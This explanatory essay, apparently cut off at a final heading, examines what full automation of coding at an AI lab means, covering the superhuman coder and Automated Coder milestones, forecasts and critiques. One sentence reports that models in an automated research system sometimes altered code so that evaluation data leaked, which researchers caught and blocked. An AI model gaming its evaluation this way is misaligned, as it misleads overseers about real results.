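# What it means to fully automate coding in an AI lab

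## What coding work in an AI lab consists of

Full automation of coding is a milestone in forecasts of AI progress, reached when AI systems can do all the programming that a leading AI developer needs, without human programmers. AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind improve their models through long series of experiments, nearly all of which need some new code. Many forecasters expect that an AI able to write all of that code would speed up the development of the next AI. But they disagree about what "coding" includes. Some count only writing a program that somebody else has already described, while others include most of the work between a researcher's idea and a finished result.

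### Why forecasters single out coding

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs open-ended questions. They described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Thinking up hypotheses was vital but seemed to take little time, while engineering and debugging took a lot, even for senior people with planning and management duties. Eight people is a small sample, and the interviews are old by the standards of the field. Since then, AI has taken over much of the code-writing. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reported that the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems. Still, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumed that more human labor went into coding than into devising and selecting experiments.

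The other reason is that AI systems are software, so a better AI programmer can help build a better AI programmer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback loop, in which AI systems produce software improvements that lead to more capable systems, which produce further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel around the clock if the lab had the computing power to run them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research as a whole would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, but coding is only part of that research.

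### Three kinds of work

Code writing is turning a settled specification into working, tested code. A specification describes what the program must do, and it is settled when nobody still has to work out what that is.

Structuring code means deciding how to divide a codebase (all of a lab's programs), how to connect its parts, and how to keep it easy to change. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist quoted in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), complains that popular accounts reduce software engineering to "the undergrad programming part", in which a programmer implements a small function from a specification. Engineers also reorganize old code, move large systems from one language to another, and review each other's changes. How much the difference matters depends on the software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates work that requires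 understanding a complex whole from work that a programmer can finish by improving one small component after another. An AI that is good at the second kind can complete an enormous amount of coding work and still organize a difficult system badly.

Experiment design means choosing which experiments to run, setting them up to answer the question, and interpreting the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two jobs that exist at most frontier labs, though they overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets.

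Experiment design can be separated quite cleanly from implementation, at least on self-contained problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this to test "research taste", meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The AI under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments at a high level. A second AI, the Coder, implements each experiment, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results, and the Researcher never sees the code. The Coder decides how to structure the code while implementing the experiments, not as a separate step. This probably does little harm in a short project but would matter more in a codebase that hundreds of people share.

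Some people dispute the line between coding and research. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the forecaster Thomas Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. This view has some merit, because a programmer who decides what to try after a first attempt fails is already making a small research decision.

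### The tasks at the edges

Four other tasks accompany writing code: writing the specification, debugging, reviewing code, and running and monitoring training jobs. Published lists classify these tasks differently. Toner and colleagues count fixing bugs and watching an experiment for crashes as engineering. Chan and colleagues place writing and debugging code under "designing experiments" and treat running and monitoring as a separate stage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks lab work into more than sixty tasks, also puts running jobs in a separate category, along with keeping the computing clusters working.

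Each of these names covers both routine work and work that requires judgment. Debugging is the clearest example. One of Owen's interviewees guessed that it takes up about 70% of coding time "if everything after the time it doesn't work counts as debugging". Another pointed out that the hardest bugs are those where the program throws no error but the results are wrong. Watching a training job can likewise mean restarting a machine or deciding on the spot whether an expensive run is worth saving.

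Specifications and review raise a different problem, because they are the work left to human engineers once AI writes the code. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes a scale by Dan Shapiro on which the programmer first becomes a full-time reviewer of AI-written code and then something like a manager, who works on specifications and plans while AI agents do the rest. If AI writes every line of a lab's code but two hundred engineers spend their days specifying and reviewing it, whether the lab has automated coding depends on whether those two tasks count as coding.

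### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher doubts her lab's training recipe, the choices about data and settings that govern how a model learns. The recipe spreads mathematical text evenly through the training run, but she suspects the model would reason better if most of that text came near the end.

She plans a test, which is the part of the work called experiment design. Training a full-size model both ways would cost far too much, so she chooses small models that differ only in the order of their data. She wants three runs of each kind, to see how much the results vary by chance, and a set of reasoning problems that were not in any of the models' training data. She also decides in advance how large a difference would persuade her.

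Then she has to decide where the change belongs in the codebase. The quick way is to copy the program that feeds data to the model and alter the copy, but then the lab has two versions to maintain, and the next person with an idea about ordering will make a third. The slower way is to give the existing program a general schedule that anyone can set, which means changing code that other teams rely on. This is a decision about code structure, and making it well depends on what those teams are likely to want next year.

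If she picks the general schedule, the specification requires the program to accept a list of data proportions, with the points in the run at which each applies, and to behave exactly as before if the list is empty. Code writing is the step in which an engineer or an AI turns that specification into code, with tests.

The first run crashes within a minute, but the error message points to the faulty line and the repair is easy. The next fault gives no error message, only a disappointing result. Whenever a machine fails and the run resumes from a saved copy, the schedule restarts from the beginning, so the model trains on mathematics at the wrong time. One of Owen's interviewees described this difficulty with AI agents. If an agent reports that a method failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. To find the fault, somebody has to know what the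 experiment should have looked like.

A colleague reviews the repaired code and the job goes to the cluster, where somebody monitors it and steps in if the model's error rate suddenly jumps. When the runs finish, the models trained on mathematics late score two points higher. The researcher then returns to experiment design and must judge whether the difference is more than chance, whether the gain would hold in a model a hundred times larger, and what to try next.

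"Coding" can have three meanings here, each covering more of the work than the last. In the narrowest sense, it means only writing code. In a wider sense, it means software engineering, which also includes structuring and checking code. In the widest sense, it covers all implementation, including running experiments, and is close to Toner and colleagues' list of engineering tasks.

| Step | Code writing alone | Software engineering | All implementation |
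|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect that a change will help | No | No | No |
| Plan the test | No | No | No |
| Decide where the change belongs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write the specification | No | Usually | Usually |
| Write and test the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix a bug that crashes the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find a bug that only distorts the result | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Review the code | No | Yes | Yes |
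| Run and watch the training job | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Interpret the result | No | No | No |

Researchers have already joined several of the middle steps into one automatic process. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) takes a research idea, writes the code, runs the training experiment and returns a benchmark score. It works from an existing codebase, with the data and the measure of success fixed in advance. Even so, during early development the models several times changed the code in a way that leaked the future text the trained model was supposed to predict. The researchers had to freeze the evaluation settings and add a safeguard, without which such a leak could be mistaken for a discovery.

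### Coding uplift, and what a fast coder has to wait for

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2x means that they do the same work in half the time. In August 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimated an uplift of about 2x for engineers at leading AI companies. Uplift is measured against the same engineers working without AI, which nobody can observe directly once everyone uses it. Epoch AI also points out that without AI, engineers would build less or build different things, so an estimate of how long today's output would have taken by hand gives only an upper bound on the time saved.

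Uplift in coding is also not the same as uplift for the lab. Say that the mathematics experiment takes ten weeks, five of them spent on coding and five on everything else. If coding becomes instant, the other five weeks remain, and the whole job has only doubled in speed. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes instant and the rest goes on as before, the speedup is

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f*)

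This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that METR uses to model the automation of AI research. Instant coding gives a speedup of 2x when *f* is one half and 10x when *f* is nine tenths. If *f* is one half and AI only doubles the speed of coding, the ten weeks become seven and a half, a speedup of 1.33x. If AI makes coding thirty times faster, they become about five weeks and one day, a speedup of about 1.94x, which is nearly all the benefit of instant coding.

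The calculation assumes that the researcher continues the same project in the same way, but she might not. If writing code took almost no effort, she could test twenty orderings of the data where she would once have tested one. The effect could also be the opposite. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that people must do because AI cannot yet.

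Twenty orderings also need about twenty times the computing power of one. The AI Futures Project therefore expects further gains in coding to matter less and less as a lab runs short of computing power for experiments. In a rough illustration from Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve only 15% faster. It is uncertain how tightly computing power would limit a lab that had automated all its research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that runaway progress from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

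A lab can also end up waiting for somebody to choose which twenty orderings to test and which result deserves a full-size run. More hardware does not always make up for poor choices. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI research agent did no better with more powerful processors, and the researchers concluded that its experiment design was limiting its performance.

### Five questions for any definition

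Two people can both predict "full automation of coding" and have quite different events in mind. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Which work must the AI do? The table above gives the main choices. A definition that covers only code writing is much easier to satisfy than one that includes code structure or the running of experiments.
2. Against which human baseline? The AI might have to match an average engineer, the best engineer in the company, or the whole coding staff together. It also matters whether those people have AI tools of their own.
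3. At what speed and cost? An AI that can do every task, but takes longer than an engineer or costs more to run, may change little about how a lab works.
4. May humans remain? Staron, in *Levels of automated code development*, describes a six-level scale by Zhenhan Chen and colleagues. On its middle level the AI carries out whole tasks but a human is the final fallback when something fails. Only on the top level does the AI handle all recovery itself, in any kind of software.
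5. Who can observe it? Toner and colleagues found that outside evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that public evidence could lag further if a lab keeps its most powerful systems to itself, so employees might know that the milestone had passed well before anyone else could check.

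## The superhuman coder in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its coding in March 2027. About a year later the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on the story, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

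The AI 2027 team forecast the automation of coding as the first step toward automating AI research, as Lifland explained in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). They called an AI that reaches this step a superhuman coder, or SC.

### Two forms of the definition

Lifland and Jurkovic, whose forecast accompanied the story, defined the SC twice. In the short form, it is an AI that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does" and is also much faster and cheaper. (An "AGI company" is a leading AI lab. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost everything.)

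The detailed definition specifies how much "faster" and "cheaper" the AI must be. It must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing budget. The AI must also be able to handle tasks in any of the researchers' areas of expertise. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the version posted to the Alignment Forum in April 2025, has the same wording, so the definition did not change when the forecasters revised their dates.

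The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an AI that writes code 30 times faster but needs many more attempts would not meet it. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that the forecasters expected a lab to spend on automating research by the time an SC arrived. "Cheaper" therefore means that the lab can run many copies on that share, and the detailed form of the definition sets no price per task.

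The SC's work includes implementing experiments but not thinking them up or deciding which matter most, so it is close to the widest of the three meanings of coding described earlier. Human researchers may still make those choices. The forecasters expected the first SC to match or exceed the median researcher at a leading lab in research taste, but they did not require it.

The human baseline is less consistent. The speed requirement refers to the best engineer, but elsewhere in the forecast an SC must do as good a job as all the company's programmers combined. In the podcast, Lifland said an AI qualifies if the lab would be equally happy with it or with 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up 30 times. The humans in this comparison work without AI. In a later restatement, the AI Futures Project also made each of them as competent as the lab's best.

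The speed and number of copies in this definition raise the standard the AI has to meet, but they are easy to misread as helping it pass. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, first thought the definition meant that 30 times as many agents, each 30 times faster, would together match the existing human workforce.

### Thirty times thirty

To have a superhuman coder (SC), a lab with 200 research engineers must be able to run 6,000 copies of it, each coding 30 times as fast as the lab's best engineer. Together, the copies would do as much coding as 180,000 engineers of that caliber, or 900 for every research engineer at the lab.

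This speeds up the lab's projects by far less than 900 times. In the ten-week experiment of the previous section, coding thirty times faster cut that work from five weeks to about a day. Splitting the work among thirty agents could save at most the remaining day.

The figure of 900 depends on how the labor is counted. Some work has to happen in order, so one engineer who is 30 times faster is worth more than 30 ordinary engineers working in parallel. In a December 2025 correction, Lifland assumed that it takes n² parallel workers to match one worker who is n times faster. An engineer who is 30 times faster is then worth 30 × 30 = 900 ordinary engineers, and 30 copies are worth 27,000.

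The forecasters' estimates of the effect on research were far smaller. Lifland's median guess was that an SC would make algorithms improve 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. They assumed that better algorithms accounted for only half of AI progress in 2024, with the rest coming from more computing power. If progress from computing power continues at its old pace, AI progress as a whole becomes (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times faster under Lifland's estimate. Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast in 2026 that, in the team's newer model, even unlimited coding labor makes software research only about 15 times faster.

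Now suppose the same lab has an AI that does every coding task as well as its best engineer and at the same speed, and that 5% of the lab's computing power can run 200 copies of it. The lab could move all its engineers to other work and its coding would not suffer. Most people would call that full automation of coding, but the AI is not an SC, because it is 30 times too slow and the lab can run only a thirtieth of the copies required.

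The required number of copies also makes the milestone depend on the lab as well as the AI. A lab that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies on 5% of it, and a lab that halves its engineering staff needs only half as many. Either change could let an AI reach the milestone without getting better at coding, if too few copies was the only thing holding it back.

### The first method: extending the time horizon

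Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the SC's arrival in two ways. The simpler one uses time horizon, METR's measure of the longest tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded at 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.5 months and forecast when the horizons would be long enough for an SC.

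Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a task an AI must be able to do to be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought an AI that could do six-month tasks in a real lab could probably automate large coding projects, but that METR's tests made AI look better than it would in such a lab. The test tasks came with clearer feedback than real work, and the people who set the human times were not the best engineers and did not know the code. In one comparison, such people took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. Jurkovic pointed out that the human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might overtake people at many coding tasks long before it could manage a ten-year one.

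How much this disagreement matters depends on the shape of the trend. Each forecaster gave 40% to 50% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and a similar probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% went to a slowing trend.) The time needed for *n* doublings is then

exponential: 4.5 × *n* months

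superexponential: 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Time horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% range) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

The table counts working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000. Using Lifland's requirement instead of Jurkovic's delays the SC by more than two years on the exponential trend, but by only eight months on the superexponential trend. Raising the requirement from Lifland's to infinity adds only another eight months on the superexponential trend.

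The time horizon covers only part of the definition. The forecasters counted a task only if the AI was at least as fast and cheap as a human, which the human-speed AI described above would be. They added about four months for the rest of the speed and cost requirement, then subtracted about one month because labs may have better models than they release. They also shortened the whole forecast to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

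### The second method: benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic AI research tasks. The forecasters first estimated when AI would score about as well as the best human given eight hours per task. They then listed what such an AI still couldn't do in a real lab and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

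| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects, with clear instructions and tests provided | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change more than 20,000 lines in files totaling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
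| Specialization | Work on a leading lab's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The figures are median estimates in months. The last column comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project.

This list shows what an SC does more clearly than the definition does. By the third gap, the AI has to turn a vague request into a working program, so its job includes writing the specification. Closing the second and fourth gaps takes some skill with code structure, although a line count doesn't measure whether the AI has left a codebase easy to change. The sixth is the only gap that the human-speed AI could fail to close.

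A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole approach, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires, so they tend to discover new gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, but accepted the warning, since people had once thought chess required general intelligence. The last row of the table allows for such surprises, but its size is a guess about things nobody had thought of.

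### The 2025 dates and FutureSearch's dissent

The time horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The benchmarks and gaps method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy, they arrived at medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. The ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 80% range running from 2026 to some time after 2050.

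Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, explained why FutureSearch expected the superhuman coder to take longer to arrive. The biggest disagreement was about feedback. Labs train AI with signals such as whether a program passes its tests, and Schwarz doubted that this would work for tasks without such signals. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers may need nearly that long to produce training examples or check the AI's answers. FutureSearch also thought that changing a huge codebase was a different kind of problem from changing a small one, and might require new training methods. And it expected agents to have trouble working together, since even a narrow project requires them to decide which approach to try first, divide the work, and combine the results.

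These doubts are mostly about quality, but Schwarz also disputed the efficiency requirement. FutureSearch expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland had relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. Partly for that reason, FutureSearch allowed about seven months more for this gap than Lifland and Jurkovic did. Most of that delay doesn't matter if the question is only whether AI could replace a lab's engineers.

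People easily leave out the numbers when they repeat the definition. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), which moved the company's own date from 2032 to 2031, uses only the short form and treats the SC as a proxy for AGI. "Much faster and cheaper" could describe an AI that works at three times an engineer's speed, which would fall far short of the detailed definition.

### titotal's critique

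In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. The forecasters replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Much of the exchange concerned how well the model fitted past data, but some of it bears on whether a time horizon can represent the SC at all.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *d* of the time before, then infinitely many doublings take

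*T* / (1 − *d*) months

With the forecasters' values, this is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting time horizon. An AI that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. The forecasters replied that one should not change the starting point alone, because a less capable AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve and its first doubling should take longer.

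That deals with the starting point fairly well. But the formula also omits the time horizon an SC requires, so the thresholds in the earlier table make little difference on the superexponential trend. A forecast on the exponential trend needs a fairly precise value for that horizon, and the two forecasters' medians differed by a factor of more than eighty.

The forecasters defended the curve mainly by arguing that time horizons must eventually become infinite. They measure a task's length by the time people need for it, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend would never reach. They were more confident of this in December than in April, when they wrote in a footnote to their forecast that it was unclear whether time horizons would ever be infinite. METR's measure depends on the AI's own success rate, so an AI could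 beat humans at very long tasks and still have a finite time horizon because it fails most of them.

To explain why they had changed their minds, they imagined human coders sped up 100 times. Such a coder can make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, which is above the 80% threshold. But this assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coder can recognize the one that worked. Recognizing success is often the hard part of AI research, as with the fault in the previous section that produced a disappointing result but no error message.

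A finite time horizon would be enough for an SC if it covered the longest and messiest projects that a lab's engineers take on, because no lab has infinitely long coding tasks. But nobody has established what length on METR's tests corresponds to those projects. In the AI Futures Project's update of December 2025, Kokotajlo was still unsure whether a time horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether an SC would need one of a hundred years.

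The forecasters also conceded that their code misestimated how much AI would help research before the SC arrived. Halfway to the SC, it had AI speeding up progress by a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting this alone delayed Lifland's median by about nine months. The correction, changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own changes together moved his median on the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters also agreed that a graph they had publicized did not come from the model, and that the RE-Bench step had little point.

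But they did not accept that the model was bad. They thought they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% probability, and they argued that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They also agreed with titotal that many curves fit the past data. The range of possible curves supports their claim that 2027 was possible, but it leaves little reason to trust any particular date.

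### The move to a weaker milestone

That same month, the AI Futures Project released a new model with a different headline milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). An AC must be able to replace a lab's whole coding staff, but the efficiency requirement is weaker. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that there were "various reasons" for the change but did not list them.

Two difficulties with the SC probably contributed. First, thirtyfold speed and numbers may come well after the change that matters most to the forecast. Lifland expects that by the time an AI can replace every human coder, it will be much better than people at most coding tasks, because replacing them all means matching them even where AI is weakest. Research would then already be moving much faster, whether or not the AI met the SC's figures.

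The other is that the efficiency requirement was hard to forecast. Lifland had estimated 6.9 months for it, but in December 2025 he found that he had considered speed and cost instead of speed and the number of copies. Redoing the calculation gave about 8 months from one set of data and 23 from another. The efficiency requirement matters much less for the AC. The human-speed AI with 200 copies would be good enough, even though it falls short of the SC requirements for both speed and number of copies by a factor of thirty.

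## The Automated Coder: one milestone in three wordings

The AI Futures Project has defined the Automated Coder (AC) in three ways. Under the replacement wording, which appears in the main text of its December 2025 post, an AC can do all of a leading lab's coding and replace its entire coding staff.

In a footnote to the same post, the forecasters gave the checkable version that they used in their model, here called the present-day test. A present-day lab would be given the AI, with 5% of the lab's computing power to run it on, and would lose all its human coders. The AI is an AC if the lab would then work as fast as it would with those coders and no AI.

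The layoff wording appeared in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defined AC as the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead kept this wording almost unchanged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Later in that update, they describe AC more simply as the point at which AIs alone can do every kind of coding task and you would "rather hire only AIs than only humans".

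### A lab that passes and still needs its engineers

A lab's monthly coding output is *H* if its engineers work without AI, *A* if AIs work without the engineers, and *B* if they work together. An AI passes the present-day test if *A* is at least as large as *H*. The layoff wording is nearly equivalent, because a lab that gives up its engineers produces *A* and a lab that gives up AI produces *H*. Neither condition depends on *B*, the lab's actual output.

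Suppose the engineers alone would produce 100 units of output, the AIs alone 110, and both together 300. Losing the engineers would cut the lab's output by 63%, to 110, and losing the AIs would cut it by 67%, to 100. The lab would rather lose the engineers, so it meets the layoff wording, even though it still needs them for most of its output and doesn't actually have to give up either.

Figures like these are possible when people and AIs are good at different parts of the work. Suppose every unit has an easy part and a hard part, and engineers working alone spend slightly more than half their time on the hard part. If AIs do the easy part in almost no time, the engineers have time to do the hard part of 190 units instead of 100. The AIs are slower at the hard part but can do it for another 110 units, bringing the total to 300.

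The engineers in this lab add 190 units to what the AIs could produce alone, nearly twice what the engineers would produce in a lab with no AI. The lab might well want to hire more engineers. Its coding is "fully automated" only in the sense that AIs alone could do all of it, about as fast as the human staff could without AI.

The replacement wording agrees with the other two if an AC only has to replace the work the staff would have done without AI. But most people who hear that an AI can replace a lab's whole coding staff would probably assume that the staff could leave without much loss. For that to be true in this lab, the AIs would have to produce nearly 300 units alone.

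Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026, used farming to explain why the two losses can add up to more than 100%. Without machinery, farm output would probably fall by well over 90%, and without people it would fall by 100%, since the machines would just sit there. Cotra distinguished three milestones for any kind of work:

- Adequacy: machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
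- Parity: losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

The AC is close to parity for coding. Others use "full automation" to mean something more demanding. Under Cotra's own definition, AI research as a whole is fully automated if firing all of a lab's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses about 5%. The table applies these thresholds to coding in the example lab.

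| Milestone | What the AIs must produce alone | Is 110 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | More than 0 | Yes |
| Parity, or roughly AC | More than 100 | Yes |
| Full automation, Cotra's threshold | More than 225 | No |
| Full automation, Greenblatt's threshold | About 285 | No |
| Supremacy | More than 300 | No |

The table keeps joint output at 300 for simplicity. In practice, better AIs would also make the engineers more productive, so the last three thresholds would rise as the AIs improved.

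### Large uplift without independence

Coding uplift can be large even if AIs produce nothing on their own. A reader of the August update raised this problem on the AI Futures Project's blog, arguing that however much AI multiplies a programmer's output, with no programmers the output is still zero, so the forecasters needed evidence of AIs working independently. One of the forecasters replied that AIs will gradually take on more of the coding until they do all of it, which makes uplift a valid proxy for how close they are to that point.

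The reader's arithmetic also holds in the AI Futures Model. A commenter who had discussed the model with its developers summarized its equations under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model divides coding into a continuous range of tasks and combines the labor on them as

coding labor = (average of *G*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2 by default

Here *G* is the labor on a given task by both humans and AIs. Because ρ is negative, plenty of labor on one task cannot make up for having none on another.

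Suppose AIs can do half the tasks at no cost and cannot do the other half at all. The engineers all move to the second half, doubling the labor there. Total coding labor becomes (½ × 2⁻²)^(−1/2), or about 2.8 times its old level. If the engineers then leave, it falls to zero, so the AIs have not reached even adequacy, despite nearly tripling the lab's coding.

The developers set the model so that AIs can first do 100% of coding tasks at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. In reality, an AI might do the last task so slowly that the lab would still be better off with humans alone. The forecaster's reply is reasonable if the last tasks are only a little harder than the rest. If they are much harder, uplift could keep growing for a long time before AIs could work alone. The AI Futures Project allows for this with a setting for how difficulty varies across tasks, including whether there is a long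 tail of hard ones.

### Moving the baseline or the budget

The human baseline is a coding staff without AI. If the staff had their usual AI tools, the AIs in the example would need to produce 300 units instead of 100. "Without AI" is a little vague, since programmers used automatic code completion long before AI agents. Greenblatt avoids this problem in his definition of parity, which compares losing the humans with going back to the AI of 2020.

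None of the three wordings specifies who counts as a coder. At many labs the researchers program too, and an AC cannot be meant to replace all of them, because somebody has to choose the experiments. Greenblatt's milestone of parity in AI research, by contrast, covers everyone at the company who can program or has done machine learning research. A reader of Redwood Research's blog was puzzled that Greenblatt thought an AC would likely arrive before this parity. The order is probably due to the AC having a smaller group of people to outperform.

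The present-day test also requires the AC to handle the coding that a lab needs now, whereas the layoff wording applies to whatever lab exists when someone applies it. By then, AIs may have written most of a codebase that no engineer knows well. Engineers without AI might produce only 60 units there, compared with 100 in today's lab. If the AIs could produce 80 units in either lab, they would meet the layoff wording but fail the present-day test. The opposite could happen if the lab's work had shifted toward tasks that AIs do badly.

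Whether AIs qualify also depends on the computing budget. The AIs in the example produce 110 units using 5% of the lab's computing power. If they had only 4% and output fell in proportion, they would produce 88 and fail. With 10%, AIs half as productive would pass. A commenter on the December post imagined a lab that achieves an AC in 2031 but cannot afford to use it widely until 2035. One of the forecasters replied that the AC would arrive in 2035, since efficiency is part of the definition, and that the lab would have "a very expensive replication of AC abilities" in 2031.

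The layoff wording has no such limit. A lab might need 20% of its computing power to run AIs that match its engineers, and still prefer the AIs if it could do without the experiments it would otherwise have run on the extra 15%. The engineers' salaries could also affect its preference, although they are irrelevant to the present-day test.

Even when the baseline and the budget are fixed, people can disagree about what the AI must be able to do. In the discussion of the April update on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland gave his median estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need as 125 years, and Kokotajlo's as one year. Lifland thought they differed mostly because Kokotajlo expected an AC to need less reliability and to face shorter tasks. Part of the difference came from how to count time when many people work in parallel. If twelve engineers finish a project in a month, it takes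 a year of labor but only a month on the calendar.

### Coding without research taste

The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Better coding lets a lab implement experiments faster, and better research taste helps it choose them and learn from them. The model combines the two as

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and on the computing power available for experiments, so automating coding raises only one of its two inputs. Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments. In one set of default values, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the same experiments would be 3.7 times as valuable with the second researcher's taste.

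An AC doesn't have to meet any standard of research taste. The forecasters estimate separately how much taste the first AC will have, and the more it has, the sooner they expect AI to automate the rest of the research.

The researcher who wanted to move mathematical text to the end of the training run could describe the change to an AC in ordinary language. The AC would choose between copying the data program and giving the existing one a general schedule, then write and check the code. It would also have to find the fault that restarted the schedule after every machine failure, because the engineers it replaces would have had to.

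But the AC doesn't need to come up with the idea that the order of the data matters, or know how to design a fair test of it. The researcher still has to decide what the results mean for a full-size model.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would have to do these things as well. The AI Futures Project defines it as an AI that can fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete. The test again uses a present-day lab, but the SAR's research taste must be as good as that of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one, while an AC only has to match the existing coding staff.

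The SAR must also qualify as an AC, using 5% of the lab's computing power for coding. It gets another 1% for research taste. Coding gets the larger budget because it currently takes up more human labor.

"Fully automated" means something stronger for a SAR than for an AC. In the model, AIs replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs. The developers acknowledged that the model does not really capture people and AIs choosing better together than either would alone. Once AI surpasses every researcher's taste, the gap between 110 and 300 in the example therefore has no real counterpart in the model, though it might in an actual lab.

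The commenter who summarized the equations doubted that the two skills are separate and suggested they may be two ends of a spectrum from small tasks to large ones. Another commenter argued that researchers learn taste by watching experiments, rather than having it as a general ability, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. An AC that ran all of a lab's experiments would see more of them than any person. If it could learn from them, it might acquire much of the taste that the definition does not require.

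### Where code structure falls

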